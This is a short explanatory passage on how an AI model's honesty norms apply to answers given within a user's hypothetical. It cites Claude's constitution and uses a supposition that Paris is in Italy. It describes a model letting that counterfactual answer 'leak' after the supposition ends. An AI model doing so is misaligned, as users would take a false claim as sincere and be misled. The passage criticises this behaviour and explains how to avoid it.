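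The difference also matters to developers. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions. Arguing a side, playing a role the user has set up and answering within a framework that is clear from context do not count as lying. "Italy" is therefore an acceptable answer while the supposition lasts. Once the user sets the supposition aside, that framework no longer applies, and the user will take the answer as a sincere claim about the world. The rule therefore does not excuse a leaked answer, whichever of the four causes produced it.

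The case is harder when the user asks only "Where is Paris?" without signalling that the scenario has ended, because they may still be asking within it. A model can avoid misleading anyone by saying that Paris is in Italy in the scenario and in France in reality.
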